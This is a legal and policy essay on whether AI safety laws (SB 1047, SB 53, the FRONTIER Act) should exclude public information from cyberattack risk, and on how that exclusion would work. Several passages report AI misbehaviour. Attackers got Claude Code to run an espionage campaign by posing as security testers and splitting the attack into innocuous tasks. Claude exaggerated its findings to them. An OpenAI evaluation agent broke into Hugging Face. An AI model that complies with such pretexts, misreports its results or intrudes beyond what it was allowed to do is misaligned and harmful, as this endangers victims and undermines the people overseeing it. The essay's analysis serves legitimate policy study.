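US export law has long treated published information differently from unpublished information. The Export Administration Regulations control exports of many goods, software and technical knowledge, including items with both civilian and military uses. Under the rule in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, most unclassified technology and software falls outside those regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution.

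Material counts as public if someone posts it on a public website, puts it in an open library, distributes it without limit at a conference that interested members of the public can generally attend, or sells it by subscription to any individual who wants to subscribe. SB 53 has no such list, so it would be harder to decide whether the BlueKeep exploit in Immunity's commercial product was "publicly accessible".

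The rule also applies to work published without permission. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes an official answer about a researcher whose Department of Energy grant required clearance before publication. The export regulations did not apply to the paper, although the researcher could face penalties under other laws for ignoring the grant's terms.

The analogy with AI laws is strongest when a model repeats a published document. In both settings, a government gains little by restricting one source of material that anyone can get elsewhere, and a rule based on publication is fairly easy to apply.

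The reasoning for excluding public information applies less well when a model changes the material. The test under the export rule is whether someone has published the technology or software itself, whereas SB 53 uses a looser test, "substantially similar." Unlike a published manual, a model can also adapt its answer to a user's target, correct the user's mistakes and keep helping until the attack works.

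The export rule also has exceptions. Some published encryption software remains subject to export controls unless it meets further conditions. Certain firearm files posted online also remain controlled if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun, its frame or its receiver. A working exploit is more like these files than like an article, because a person can run it without understanding it. California's exclusion has no exception for ready-to-use material, so the export precedent supports a narrower clause than the one California enacted.

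### Information that is public but out of reach

The first three reasons assume that people who could find the information could also use it, which is often wrong for software flaws. In July 2019, someone posted slides on GitHub, mostly in Chinese, that explained much of how to turn a BlueKeep crash into control of a machine. Anyone could download the slides, but only a few specialists could use them to write an exploit.

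If a model had translated the slides and explained each step to a beginner, all the information would have been public, so a developer could have argued that the exclusion applied. But the beginner might have been unable to write the exploit without the model, which would make the model a but-for cause of the attack under the sponsors' test. The exclusion could then cover a case that its main justification does not.

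SB 1047's sponsors saw this problem. Calvin explained that the "ordinary person" wording would keep "the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" within the definition of critical harm. SB 53 dropped that wording, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the same danger in its analysis of the bill. The committee cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students tested whether chatbots could help people without specialist training create a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the students had identified four potential pathogens and obtained detailed protocols.

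Kapoor and colleagues were less worried about this kind of information, noting that lacking it might not be a major barrier to a biological attack. Someone with a protocol still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Cyberattacks have fewer of these barriers. An attacker must still find and reach vulnerable machines, but an exploit is text that a computer can run, so help understanding public material can bring a person much closer to an attack.

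Supporters reply that SB 53 excludes only information that is public in a "substantially similar" form. If a model combines ten scattered papers into a plan that nobody has published, the plan may not qualify for the exclusion, even if every fact in it is public. This reply works for synthesis but is weaker for translation and tutoring, where the model may add no information.

The other reply is that a test based on skill could leave the exclusion covering almost nothing. Vendors write advisories for administrators, and an ordinary person can't do much with one. If "accessible" means that such a person can use the information, very little exploit knowledge counts as public, but almost every advisory and proof of concept does if being able to download it is enough. A legislature could avoid both results by asking how much harder the attack would be without the model, but developers would then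 have to make the uncertain estimate that the exclusion spares them.

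## The case that the exclusion protects developers too little

Some critics of SB 1047 thought the exclusion protected developers much less than supporters claimed, especially after legislators limited it in August 2024 to information that "an ordinary person" could reach. A developer that wrongly relied on it could have faced large penalties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the maximum for a first offence at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for repeat violations at 30 percent. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

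### The "ordinary person" dispute

The fullest argument about the wording took place on LessWrong in September 2024, after the legislature passed the bill and before Newsom vetoed it. The AI researcher Leo Gao, who supported the bill, wrote in *My takes on SB-1047* (2024) that a model's help did not count if the information was already publicly accessible. For example, if a terrorist got the same advice from a model as from Google, the developer would not be responsible.

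A critic replied that the exclusion was narrower than that, because it protected only information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". Courts in negligence cases often ask what an ordinary person would know, such as that ice makes roads slippery. The critic thought such a person would not know much of what programmers consider basic. On that reading, a developer might be liable for a catastrophe because its model had repeated something from a first-year computing textbook.

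The bill's supporters answered that this could be a fair result. If jargon had kept someone from finding or understanding a document and the model had explained it, a court should at least consider whether the model materially contributed to the harm. The court would then ask whether the attack would have happened anyway. If the attacker could cheaply have hired an unscrupulous expert, the explanation probably made no material difference. The critic said this conceded the point, because supporters had first promised that public information never counted and were now arguing that developers should sometimes be held responsible for explaining it.

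Another commenter thought the critic had misread the clause, which depended on what an ordinary person could access, not on what that person already knew. Someone who has never heard of a buffer overflow can still look it up. A smaller chatbot's answers could also count as public information, since SB 1047 ruled out only covered models and their derivatives as sources. The commenter believed smaller models already gave ordinary people access to nearly all published knowledge, so a developer would face liability only if its covered model did something close to original intellectual work.

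The access reading fits the words better, since "accessible" normally describes whether someone can get something. But Calvin had explained the amendment in terms of skill, and his example was an expert synthesis of obscure papers, each of which a member of the public might have been able to obtain. The Chinese-language BlueKeep slides on GitHub would have been public under the access reading but perhaps not under Calvin's. A court might have given his account little weight because he worked for a sponsor, not the legislature, but a developer could not have known in advance whether it would.

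One participant concluded that people should publish useful but dangerous knowledge so clearly that any ordinary person would understand it. SB 1047's exclusion would have covered such material, because it did not depend on why someone had made the material public.

### Teachers and chatbots

The critic also asked why the law should treat a model more harshly than a human teacher. Suppose someone makes excellent videos about bioengineering. Students love them and some go on to found companies, but one viewer uses the lessons to make a weapon and kills people. The critic expected America's free-speech norms to protect the teacher. If a model had taught the subject equally well and one user had done the same thing, SB 1047 could have made the developer liable. The critic compared this with governments tolerating deaths from coal pollution but holding nuclear plants to extreme safety standards.

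The commenter who had defended the access reading answered that a chatbot, unlike a video, works with one person at a time and can help with every step. If the teacher had privately coached the killer through designing and releasing the weapon, investigators would reasonably have asked whether the teacher was an accomplice. The commenter added that, as far as anyone knows, untrained people do not watch videos and then carry out large chemical or biological attacks. If untrained people began carrying out such attacks a few years after capable models appeared, the commenter would think the models were probably part of the reason.

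The point about individual help applies well to cyberattacks, because a model can read the error message from a failed exploit and suggest a correction, which no video can do. The point about untrained attackers is weaker. The commenter accepted that amateurs had probably written some damaging early viruses, but doubted that a beginner could do the same today without becoming an expert along the way. Yet in October 2016, weeks after the source code of the Mirai malware appeared on a hacker forum, attackers used it to disrupt access to Twitter, Netflix and other large sites. One participant, who was a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty. The damage was probably well below SB 1047's $500 million threshold, but public code sometimes lets young or inexperienced people cause serious disruption.

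The comparison with a private tutor is also imperfect, because a developer may know as little about a user's plans as the person who made the videos. American law usually treats someone as an accomplice only if they knew about the crime or meant to help. A tutor hears what the student is planning, but a company whose model holds millions of conversations may know nothing about the one in which a user plans a crime. If the company has published the model's weights, it can't see the conversations at all.

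In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, gave a different reason for holding developers responsible. It said courts would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But developers can in principle train a model to avoid helping with destruction, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. Mozilla (2024), writing two weeks later with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, thought open models were closer to ordinary software such as a word processor, whose developer can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

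These two positions differ over how much control a developer has, and open models are the hardest case. A developer can train an open model to refuse, but users can remove that training after release. The exclusion would have mattered more to developers of open models than to companies that can monitor and block requests, because it removed some harmful outputs from the assessment.

### Unclear standards and help that is not information

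In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional the week Wiener introduced the bill, the policy analyst Dean Ball described a hypothetical phishing attack. A hacker tells a model in broken English that he is the IT director of a wastewater plant and needs all employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished email, and the hacker adds a malicious link and forges the sender's address. Ball showed that GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, would write the email, and asked how any developer could rule out such misuse before training a model.

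A reader later told Ball that the new exclusion had solved the problem, since people can correct an email without a covered model. Ball replied in the comments at Hyperdimensional that the bill was much improved, but that he still objected to its unclear safety standards and unpredictable liability.

The reader's answer does not fit the clause well. The exclusion covered *information* that was public elsewhere, and an email written for one wastewater plant is not in any public source, even if thousands of people could have written it. The reader was comparing how hard the harm would be to cause with and without the model, a test that legislators had removed in June. The developer would have needed other defences, such as that an email is not "precise instructions" for a cyberattack or that the model's contribution was not material. Much of what models do for users is produce new material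 like this email, and a clause about published information gives that work little protection.

Ball returned to the bill in August in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He complained that courts would have to decide what "precise instructions" meant, and that on some definitions users could get such instructions from nearly any model by jailbreaking it (tricking it out of its safety training). The exclusion would have given developers limited help with this problem, because the more precisely instructions fit one attack, the less likely they are to match anything public, and the general material that is easy to find would mostly have fallen outside the trigger anyway. The exclusion would have mattered chiefly for instructions that were both precise and already published, such as Metasploit modules for industrial control equipment.

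Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent defender of open models, warned in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that a developer could take what it believed were reasonable precautions, only for a prosecutor to persuade a jury years later that they were not. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* notes that the standard in the final bill, "reasonable care", has hundreds of years of legal precedent. That precedent is a good answer to the general complaint, but it helps less with the exclusion. The phrase "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" was new, so judges would have had no earlier cases on what it meant for an exploit.

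Still, none of these critics objected specifically to the exclusion. In its July letter, Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the definition of critical harm by removing its catch-all item and exempting military and intelligence work, but did not mention public information. On 21 August, six days after the committee approved the "ordinary person" wording, Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a list of its remaining concerns. They included audits, court orders before any harm had occurred and short deadlines for reporting incidents, but not the exclusion. Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill, so its silence suggests at least one large developer did not think the exclusion was a serious problem.

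### The human-expert amendment

A commenter on a different LessWrong post proposed a much broader exclusion, covering both publicly available information and anything a human expert could supply. The commenter feared that SB 1047 would make it illegal to release any capable model that users could jailbreak, because a competent coding model could exploit insecure software and cause more than $500 million in damage. They argued that people already write computer viruses, so models should be allowed to as well, and that companies should secure their software instead of suing AI developers. Under the proposal, the law would still cover things that no expert can yet do, such as designing dangerous new pathogens from scratch. The commenter was also willing to limit the change to cyber risks.

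The amendment would have removed almost everything from the assistance part of SB 1047's cyber trigger. In June 2019, the public had no working exploit for BlueKeep, but several security companies said they had one. A model that produced the same exploit would have supplied only what human experts could supply. The same is true of most n-days, since a specialist can work backwards from the patch. Even zero-days would mostly have been excluded, because experts find them professionally. The only clear exceptions would have been flaws that no human could find, though a developer could always have argued that an expert would have found them with more time.

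The number of exploits would not have mattered either. An expert who needs two weeks to write one exploit would need about 38 years to write a thousand. If a model wrote them all in a weekend, each exploit would still have qualified for the exclusion, because an expert could have written it.

One reader objected that people who write viruses charge far more than a model costs to run. The commenter replied that experts also charge far more for useful work, so cheap help from a model benefits everyone else too. That is a reasonable argument for releasing the model, but it does not show that the model leaves the risk unchanged, as an exclusion based on marginal risk requires.

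In a discussion of *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, another participant compared such a model to a supply of very cheap employees who will do anything they are told. An employment agency that advertised smart staff willing to help clients commit crimes would attract police attention. Most criminals have trouble getting expert help because many experts refuse, and those who agree want money and risk prison. The amendment would have treated expertise as freely available, even though these obstacles provide much of the protection that potential victims have.

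### What "substantially similar form" changed

SB 53 doesn't have the "ordinary person" wording, so a textbook's account of buffer overflows is public even if most people couldn't follow it. That resolves the critic's original complaint. But a California developer can't use the best reply about access, which is that the public could have asked a small general-purpose chatbot to explain the same passage, because such a chatbot is also a foundation model.

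The requirement of a "substantially similar form" also leaves unclear how closely a model's output must match the public source. A model might explain a textbook passage in simpler words, translate it into Spanish or work through it using the user's own program, all of which change the form even if the underlying information stays the same. The committee's analysis adds to the doubt by summarising the clause as covering information in "substantially the same form", which sounds stricter than the statute. It also contrasts a search engine, which can direct someone to information about dangerous pathogens, with a frontier model, which can synthesise that information and guide the user. A developer would be unwise to assume that one-to-one teaching is always excluded.

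But a wrong guess costs much less under SB 53, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law also doesn't treat a statement about catastrophic risk as false or misleading if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. So a developer that gives a sensible reason for treating some outputs as public has a defence if a court later disagrees. The objection is mostly theoretical in California because the cyber trigger there doesn't cover advice to a human attacker. It would matter more under the FRONTIER Act.

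### Security researchers

Developers can also respond to uncertainty by refusing requests that the law does not require them to refuse. The disclose.io project, which promotes legal protection for people who look for software flaws in good faith, made this argument in August 2026 in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. It examined ten measures in seven states and found that none regulates researchers or makes them liable, and that none has a safe harbour for authorised research that uses a frontier model.

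The argument starts from the written safety framework that these laws require. Where a law lists cyberattacks, the developer has to describe its protections against them in the framework. Those protections tend to restrict legitimate security work too, because a penetration tester's request can look the same as a criminal's. NIST acknowledged this difficulty in draft guidance published in January 2025, which suggests refusals, request filters, monitoring of users and early access for "verified organizations". An independent researcher is likely to get access last. disclose.io concludes that state laws will make developers' filters stricter, but labels this step as its own inference. It accepts that ordinary vulnerability research falls far below the damage thresholds and that no statute requires developers to filter requests.

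The best example for this case comes from July 2026, when an OpenAI evaluation agent broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them, so they ran an open-weight model on their own machines. The incident shows that filters can obstruct legitimate defenders, but not that the laws are responsible. Although SB 53 had been in force for six months, the providers' own policies could also explain the blocking, and disclose.io says that developers were already refusing offensive requests before legislators drafted these measures.

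The public-information exclusion offers researchers little practical help. It may give a developer a reason to let its model explain published advisories and exploits, but it gives the user no right to an answer. It is also hard to build into a filter, because a filter often has to allow or block a request before the model has produced any output to compare with public sources. Much security work also involves private material. The Hugging Face staff needed an analysis of their own attack records, which no public source could have contained.

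disclose.io's proposals depend on permission instead of publication. It wants other states to copy Connecticut, which defines a cyberattack as access to a system "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so that an authorised test is not a cyberattack at all. California's trigger lacks that language, and an automated scanner on an authorised job may have no meaningful human oversight while it runs, so only the damage threshold keeps the test outside the definition. disclose.io also asks developers to publish what a researcher must do to qualify for access.

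It also proposes adding a sentence stating that nothing in the law requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith research on systems the user is authorised to test. The laws already do not require this, but the sentence would give a company's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the model answers requests for help with such research. Unlike the exclusion, the sentence would apply to unpublished exploits.

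## The case that the exclusion empties the cyber triggers

The opposite worry is that the exclusion protects developers too much. Attackers rely heavily on public material, so a law that leaves out the risk from public material may leave out most of what a model does for them. The argument follows from the wording of the laws and one claim about attackers:

1. Most cyberattacks use flaws that are already public and tools that anyone can download.
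2. The law excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get substantially similar information elsewhere.
3. Therefore the law excludes most of the help that a model gives attackers, and the cyber trigger covers very little.

This argument applies mainly to texts with an assistance trigger, such as SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 has only a conduct trigger for cyberattacks, and it is unclear whether an attack counts as information.

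### How often attackers use known flaws

Taken literally, the claim about attackers is false, because most break-ins don't start with a software flaw. The telecommunications company Verizon, which studies thousands of incidents each year, found that 31 percent of breaches began with someone exploiting a vulnerability, according to its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). That was still the most common starting point. Stolen passwords accounted for 13 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). SecurityWeek reports a similar share for Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, with exploits the way in for 32 percent of its cases and phishing for 11 percent.

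A more careful version of the claim is that attackers who exploit flaws mostly exploit known ones. The percentages above combine known flaws with zero-days, so better evidence is when attackers first used each flaw relative to its publication. In 2025, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, found its first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws. According to its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), attackers had exploited 28.96 percent of these on or before the day the CVE record was published. The first known attacks on the other 71 percent, about 630 flaws, came after publication.

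Google's figures seem to contradict this, but a few very early attacks can pull a mean down a long way. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, which means that attacks began a week before the patch on average. In 2018 the mean was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. If attackers exploit three flaws ten days after the patch and a fourth 58 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, even though three of the four flaws were already known when they were exploited.

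The timing of first use also understates how many attacks rely on known flaws, because more attackers exploit a flaw once it is public. Mandiant saw at least two groups use a 2025 flaw in Microsoft SharePoint as a zero-day, and three more used it after Microsoft released patches. React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites, became public in early December 2025. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) counted 236 valid public exploits for it within four weeks. By late January, VulnCheck's decoy systems had recorded more than 26,000 attempts to exploit it.

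Known flaws remain useful to attackers because organisations are slow to fix them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in that catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year. The median time to fully fix a catalogued flaw has meanwhile risen from 32 days to 43, according to Aspen Digital (2026), part of the Aspen Institute think tank.

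These figures describe ordinary attacks, but the laws concern only enormous ones. The most expensive attack on record, NotPetya, still fits the claim fairly well. A White House estimate put its damage at about $10 billion. The malware spread through company networks in June 2017 using EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had put EternalBlue online that April, a month after Microsoft fixed the flaw. NotPetya also used a version of Mimikatz, a free tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. But the attackers first got in by hacking the maker of a Ukrainian accounting program and tampering with its updates, and no public document could have given them that access.

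Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, fit the claim less well. Condon and colleagues found 39 flaws with 2025 identifiers that known gangs had used. More than half (56.4 percent) were discovered because criminals were already exploiting them as zero-days. In January 2026, a third still had no public or commercial exploit, which suggests the gangs were keeping their methods private.

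### Most known flaws have no public exploit

Many attacks use public flaws, but most flaws have no public exploit. Of the 40,085 flaws with 2025 identifiers, 10,480 (26 percent) had proof-of-concept code or exploit details online by the end of the year. VulnCheck classed 248 as "weaponized", and attackers had used 422 (about 1 percent).

So for roughly three in four of these flaws, a model that wrote an exploit would not have been repeating anything public. Even where public code existed, it was often poor. Condon and colleagues complain that people are using AI to produce proof-of-concept code in bulk, and that much of it is little use to defenders. A developer would have a weak case if it cited a broken script as the public version of its model's working exploit, though how weak depends on what "substantially similar" means.

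Someone defending the argument could fairly say that 26 percent understates how much of the useful material was public in 2025, because public exploits are most plentiful for the flaws that attackers care about. That may become less true as models improve. Attackers ignore the other 99 percent of flaws partly because writing an exploit takes skilled work. If a model makes that work easy, they can turn to flaws with no published exploit, and the exclusion would not cover the model's help.

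### What a model added when the tools were public

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, a product that lets the Claude model write and run programs, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Its operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

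The group behind the campaign relied overwhelmingly on public, open-source tools for penetration testing, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. Anyone could have downloaded the same software without a model. Most of the group's own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tactical work, at a speed no human team could have matched. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target's systems, finding a flaw that an attacker could use to make a server send requests on their behalf, and researching how to exploit it. Claude then wrote attack code for that system and tested it. A human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

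If an assistance trigger had applied, the exclusion would have removed only part of this help, because a model can use public tools to produce output that isn't public. Claude looked up public techniques, but the code it wrote for one victim's server, its map of the victim's network, and its list of which stolen passwords opened which systems were not public.

Anthropic's estimates come from its own logs, which outsiders can't check. The company reports that Claude often exaggerated, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work or by presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers stole information rather than destroying property or injuring anyone, so the campaign would probably have fallen short of SB 53's damage threshold anyway.

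*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis by Anthropic staff, compares GTG-1002 with other attackers. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but dozens of less dangerous users had used a similar number. GTG-1002 stood out because it had linked the techniques into an operation that ran largely by itself, a capability for which ATT&CK has no entry.

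The ordinary accounts also suggest that attackers don't mainly want a model to pass on public information. About two-thirds (560 of 832) used Claude to develop malware, and nearly as many used it to disguise files or code. Disguised malware is useful because it doesn't look like the samples that security software already recognises, so it is unlikely to have a close public match. The sample probably overstates how much attackers in general want code, since 80 percent of these users were on Claude Code.

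### Speed, scale and the choice of targets

The best reply to the argument is that speed, scale and target selection are not information. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that a shortage of skilled labour limits the number of cyberattacks, while vulnerable targets are plentiful. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They think many vulnerable companies have escaped attack because attacking them was not worth an expert's time.

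Suppose a break-in at a small company would bring a criminal $2,000 on average but take $5,000 worth of skilled work, so nobody attempts it. If a model cuts the cost to $500, that break-in and thousands like it become profitable. The model has done this by supplying labour, using only information that was already public.

Speed matters for a similar reason. Verizon says that attackers are using AI to cut the time they need to exploit known vulnerabilities from months to hours. Organisations take a median of 43 days to finish fixing a flaw, so an exploit that is ready on the first day will work against far more machines than one that takes a month, even though the advisory describing the flaw is equally public in both cases. Even the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes restricting access to advanced models, accepts that AI changes how quickly attackers can find and exploit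 flaws, though it argues that the flaws themselves "were already there".

Evidence of this from real attacks is recent and fairly thin. Mandiant's investigators wrote in Google's *M-Trends 2026* that they did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Clearer cases came later, including a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026. Aspen Digital describes how an AI agent in that attack rewrote its own exploit in 31 seconds without human direction.

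A developer could resist this reply by comparing a model's output with public sources one line at a time. The model produces commands, code and advice, and each piece may have a public counterpart. For example, a network scanner's manual gives the command that starts a scan, and a password cracker's website explains how to run the program. GTG-1002 divided its attack in a similar way, giving Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate. Under a line-by-line comparison, the exclusion could cover nearly everything, but it covers almost nothing if the developer compares the whole operation, since nobody publishes a complete attack on a particular company. SB 53 does not specify which comparison to make.

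Comparing the whole operation with public information seems more sensible, because an attacker benefits from the combination of commands and not from any single one. This comparison also fits the requirement of a "substantially similar form". On that reading, an assistance trigger still covers a lot despite the exclusion, including unpublished exploits, attack code written for one victim and plans that combine many steps.

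Under the exclusion, the cyber triggers do not cover help with finding, understanding and running an exploit that is already online. This gap does not empty the triggers, but published exploits can do damage on the scale these laws address, as NotPetya showed.

### A law that depends on knowledge and intent

Congress faced a similar problem with bomb-making instructions and solved it without a public-information exclusion. Hours after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted directions online for building a similar bomb. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to teach people to make explosives, or to distribute instructions, while intending or knowing that someone would probably use the information for a crime. The Senate approved her proposal, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with an order for a study.

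The US Department of Justice (1997) found that anyone who wanted bomb-making instructions could easily get them. The Library of Congress held at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. A bombing suspect in Kansas admitted building his devices from an article in *Reader's Digest*. The department still recommended a new criminal law.

It could do so because it treated public availability as important in one situation and not in another. If someone publishes instructions for a general audience and the same information is widely available elsewhere, the First Amendment's protection of free speech almost certainly prevents the government from punishing them, because suppressing one copy would achieve too little to justify the restriction. But if someone gives the information to a particular person in order to help with a crime, its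 availability is no defence. In the department's example, a professor of architecture may show students the blueprint of a bank, but someone who gives the blueprint to robbers to help them is an accomplice if the robbery takes place, even if the blueprint came from a textbook or a newspaper.

Congress passed the law in 1999 as section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes its two offences. The first is teaching someone to make or use a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about doing so, with the intent that somebody use this help for a federal crime of violence. The second is giving the same help to a particular person while "knowing that such person intends to use" it for such a crime. Either offence carries up to 20 years in prison.

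The statute does not cover software exploits, but suppose a similar rule did, and that in October 2019 someone had announced a plan to disable a hospital's computers and asked for help running the free BlueKeep exploit. A person who knew of the plan and explained each step could not have escaped the rule by pointing out that the exploit was on Rapid7's website. If a model had given the same explanation, its developer could have argued that the information was public and so did not count under California's exclusion.

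The explosives law is hard to apply directly to AI developers. It punishes people and companies based on what they knew or intended, and developers rarely know what a particular user is planning. It is also enforced after the event, while SB 53 requires developers to assess risks in advance.

Legislators could withhold the exclusion when a user has told the model about a plan to cause harm. A developer could test the model before release by giving it requests that state a criminal purpose and recording how often it helps. The rule would not cover users who lie about their purpose, as GTG-1002's operators did when they claimed to be security testers.

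## Whether the exclusion reaches attacks a model carries out itself

A chatbot can explain an attack to a person, who then decides whether to carry it out. An AI agent, which is a model connected to software that runs the commands it writes, can carry out the attack itself. The public-information exclusion suits chatbots much better than agents. The information a chatbot gives an attacker may already be public, but an agent that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same harm whether or not its method was in a textbook.

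The exclusion matters more when a law's trigger is assistance, which covers what a model gives to a person and much of which is information, than when the trigger is conduct, which covers what the model itself does.

### Three cases under three texts

Three simple cases show the difference:

- Repeated exploit: a person asks a model for an exploit that is already in a free public archive. The model reproduces it, and the person uses it.
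- New exploit: a model reads a public advisory and writes an exploit that nobody has published. A person uses it.
- Unsupervised agent: a person gives an agent a broad goal and leaves it alone. The agent attacks a victim using only tools that anyone can download.

The table applies only to attacks where the damage is above each law's threshold and the victim runs critical infrastructure. The second condition is there because SB 1047's cyber item covered only attacks on critical infrastructure.

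| Case | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated exploit | Meets the trigger if the exploit counts as "precise instructions"; the exclusion then removes it if an ordinary person could get the exploit | Outside the cyber trigger, so the exclusion never comes up | Outside the assistance trigger, because the help is publicly available; the exclusion would remove it too |
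| New exploit | Meets the trigger on the same condition; the exclusion then depends on whether the information was already public | Outside the cyber trigger, so the exclusion never comes up | Meets the assistance trigger if the exploit is a "cyber weapon" and the help is not publicly available; the exclusion then depends on how closely the output resembles a public source |
| Unsupervised agent | Meets the trigger; the exclusion does not appear to apply | Meets the trigger; the exclusion does not appear to apply | Meets the conduct trigger; the exclusion does not appear to apply |

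The answer is clearest under SB 53. In the enacted text archived by AGORA, the weapons item covers "providing expert-level assistance", while the cyber item covers "engaging in conduct" with no meaningful human oversight. When a person uses an exploit that a model supplied, the person conducts the attack. The model's help therefore does not appear to meet the cyber trigger, and a court would not need to decide whether the exploit was public.

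A regulator could not easily argue that the legislature meant SB 53's cyber item to cover assistance, because the July 2025 draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed covered it and the final text does not. Under *Conrad v. Medical Board of California* (1996), California courts do not put back language that the legislature left out. When a phrase appears in one provision but not in a related one, *In re Joshua A.* (2015) treats its absence as evidence of a different intention. The word "assistance" appears in SB 53's weapons item, immediately before the cyber item. Legislative Intent Service's *What is the Legislative Intent Behind a Subsequent Omission of Language* collects both cases.

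The regulator would have one other argument, but it is weak. SB 53 also covers unsupervised conduct that would be theft or extortion if a human had committed it, and section 31 of California's Penal Code makes a person who aids a theft guilty of it. A model that gives a thief an exploit might therefore meet the test. However, an accomplice has to know what the thief is planning and mean to help, which is hard to establish for a model. SB 53's item on autonomous crime also lacks the express reference to "aiding and abetting" that was in SB 1047's.

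The gap matters somewhat less when a developer assesses a new model. A model that can write an exploit from an advisory can often run the exploit too, if someone connects it to the right software. The developer may therefore have to assess the same skill as part of the risk that the model carries out an attack unsupervised. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to estimate how many people might use the model in attacks they run themselves.

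The exclusion would have mattered more under SB 1047. The California Legislature's final text covered a model "providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack. Exploit code probably qualifies, though a developer could have argued that code is a tool, not a set of instructions. If exploit code does qualify, the exclusion would have applied to an exploit the model repeated from public sources, while a new exploit would have remained open to dispute.

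The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, is harder to apply. Its assistance trigger covers "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a weapon, including a cyber weapon. Because the limit applies to the assistance rather than the weapon, reproducing a public exploit does not meet the trigger, but adapting it to a power company's unusual equipment might.

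The bill also drops "expert-level" from SB 53's weapons item. Help at any skill level could therefore count, but only if nobody has already published it.

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and SB 1047 all cover attacks that an unsupervised agent carries out. The exclusion in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act removes only risk from "information that a frontier model outputs", and SB 1047's exclusion was similarly limited to harm from information. The agent's victim is harmed by the break-in and the damage the agent does, even if the agent's tools were on a public website.

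The assumption about damage leaves out a difference in whether harm from several attacks can be combined. SB 1047's cyber item covered a "series of cyberattacks", and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". SB 53 as enacted and the FRONTIER Act require a single incident. If an agent did $2 million of damage to each of 600 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 600 incidents. For an agent that attacks many victims in turn, the single-incident requirement may matter more than the exclusion.

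### Attacks that a person supervises

In many real attacks, the model is likely to do more than advise but less than work alone. In the GTG-1002 spying campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work while human operators reviewed its results and approved attacks, sometimes within minutes. Because the operators were supervising Claude, a similar campaign that caused catastrophic damage would probably fall outside SB 53's conduct trigger, and the law has no assistance trigger for cyberattacks.

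SB 53 therefore has the odd effect of covering an agent that a criminal leaves unsupervised but perhaps not one that the criminal watches closely. The statute does not specify who must provide the oversight or for what purpose. A regulator could argue that oversight is "meaningful" only if it is meant to prevent harm. The regulator could cite *Farnow v. Superior Court* (1990), in which the California Court of Appeal repeated the rule that judges do not apply a statute's words literally if that would lead to an absurd result or defeat the statute's obvious purpose.

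A developer would answer that supervising a crime still counts as supervision, and that the legislature deliberately left out attacks in which a model merely assists. The ordinary meaning of the words probably favors the developer. The result is strange, but a legislature might reasonably have wanted SB 53 to focus on models that act without anyone in charge.

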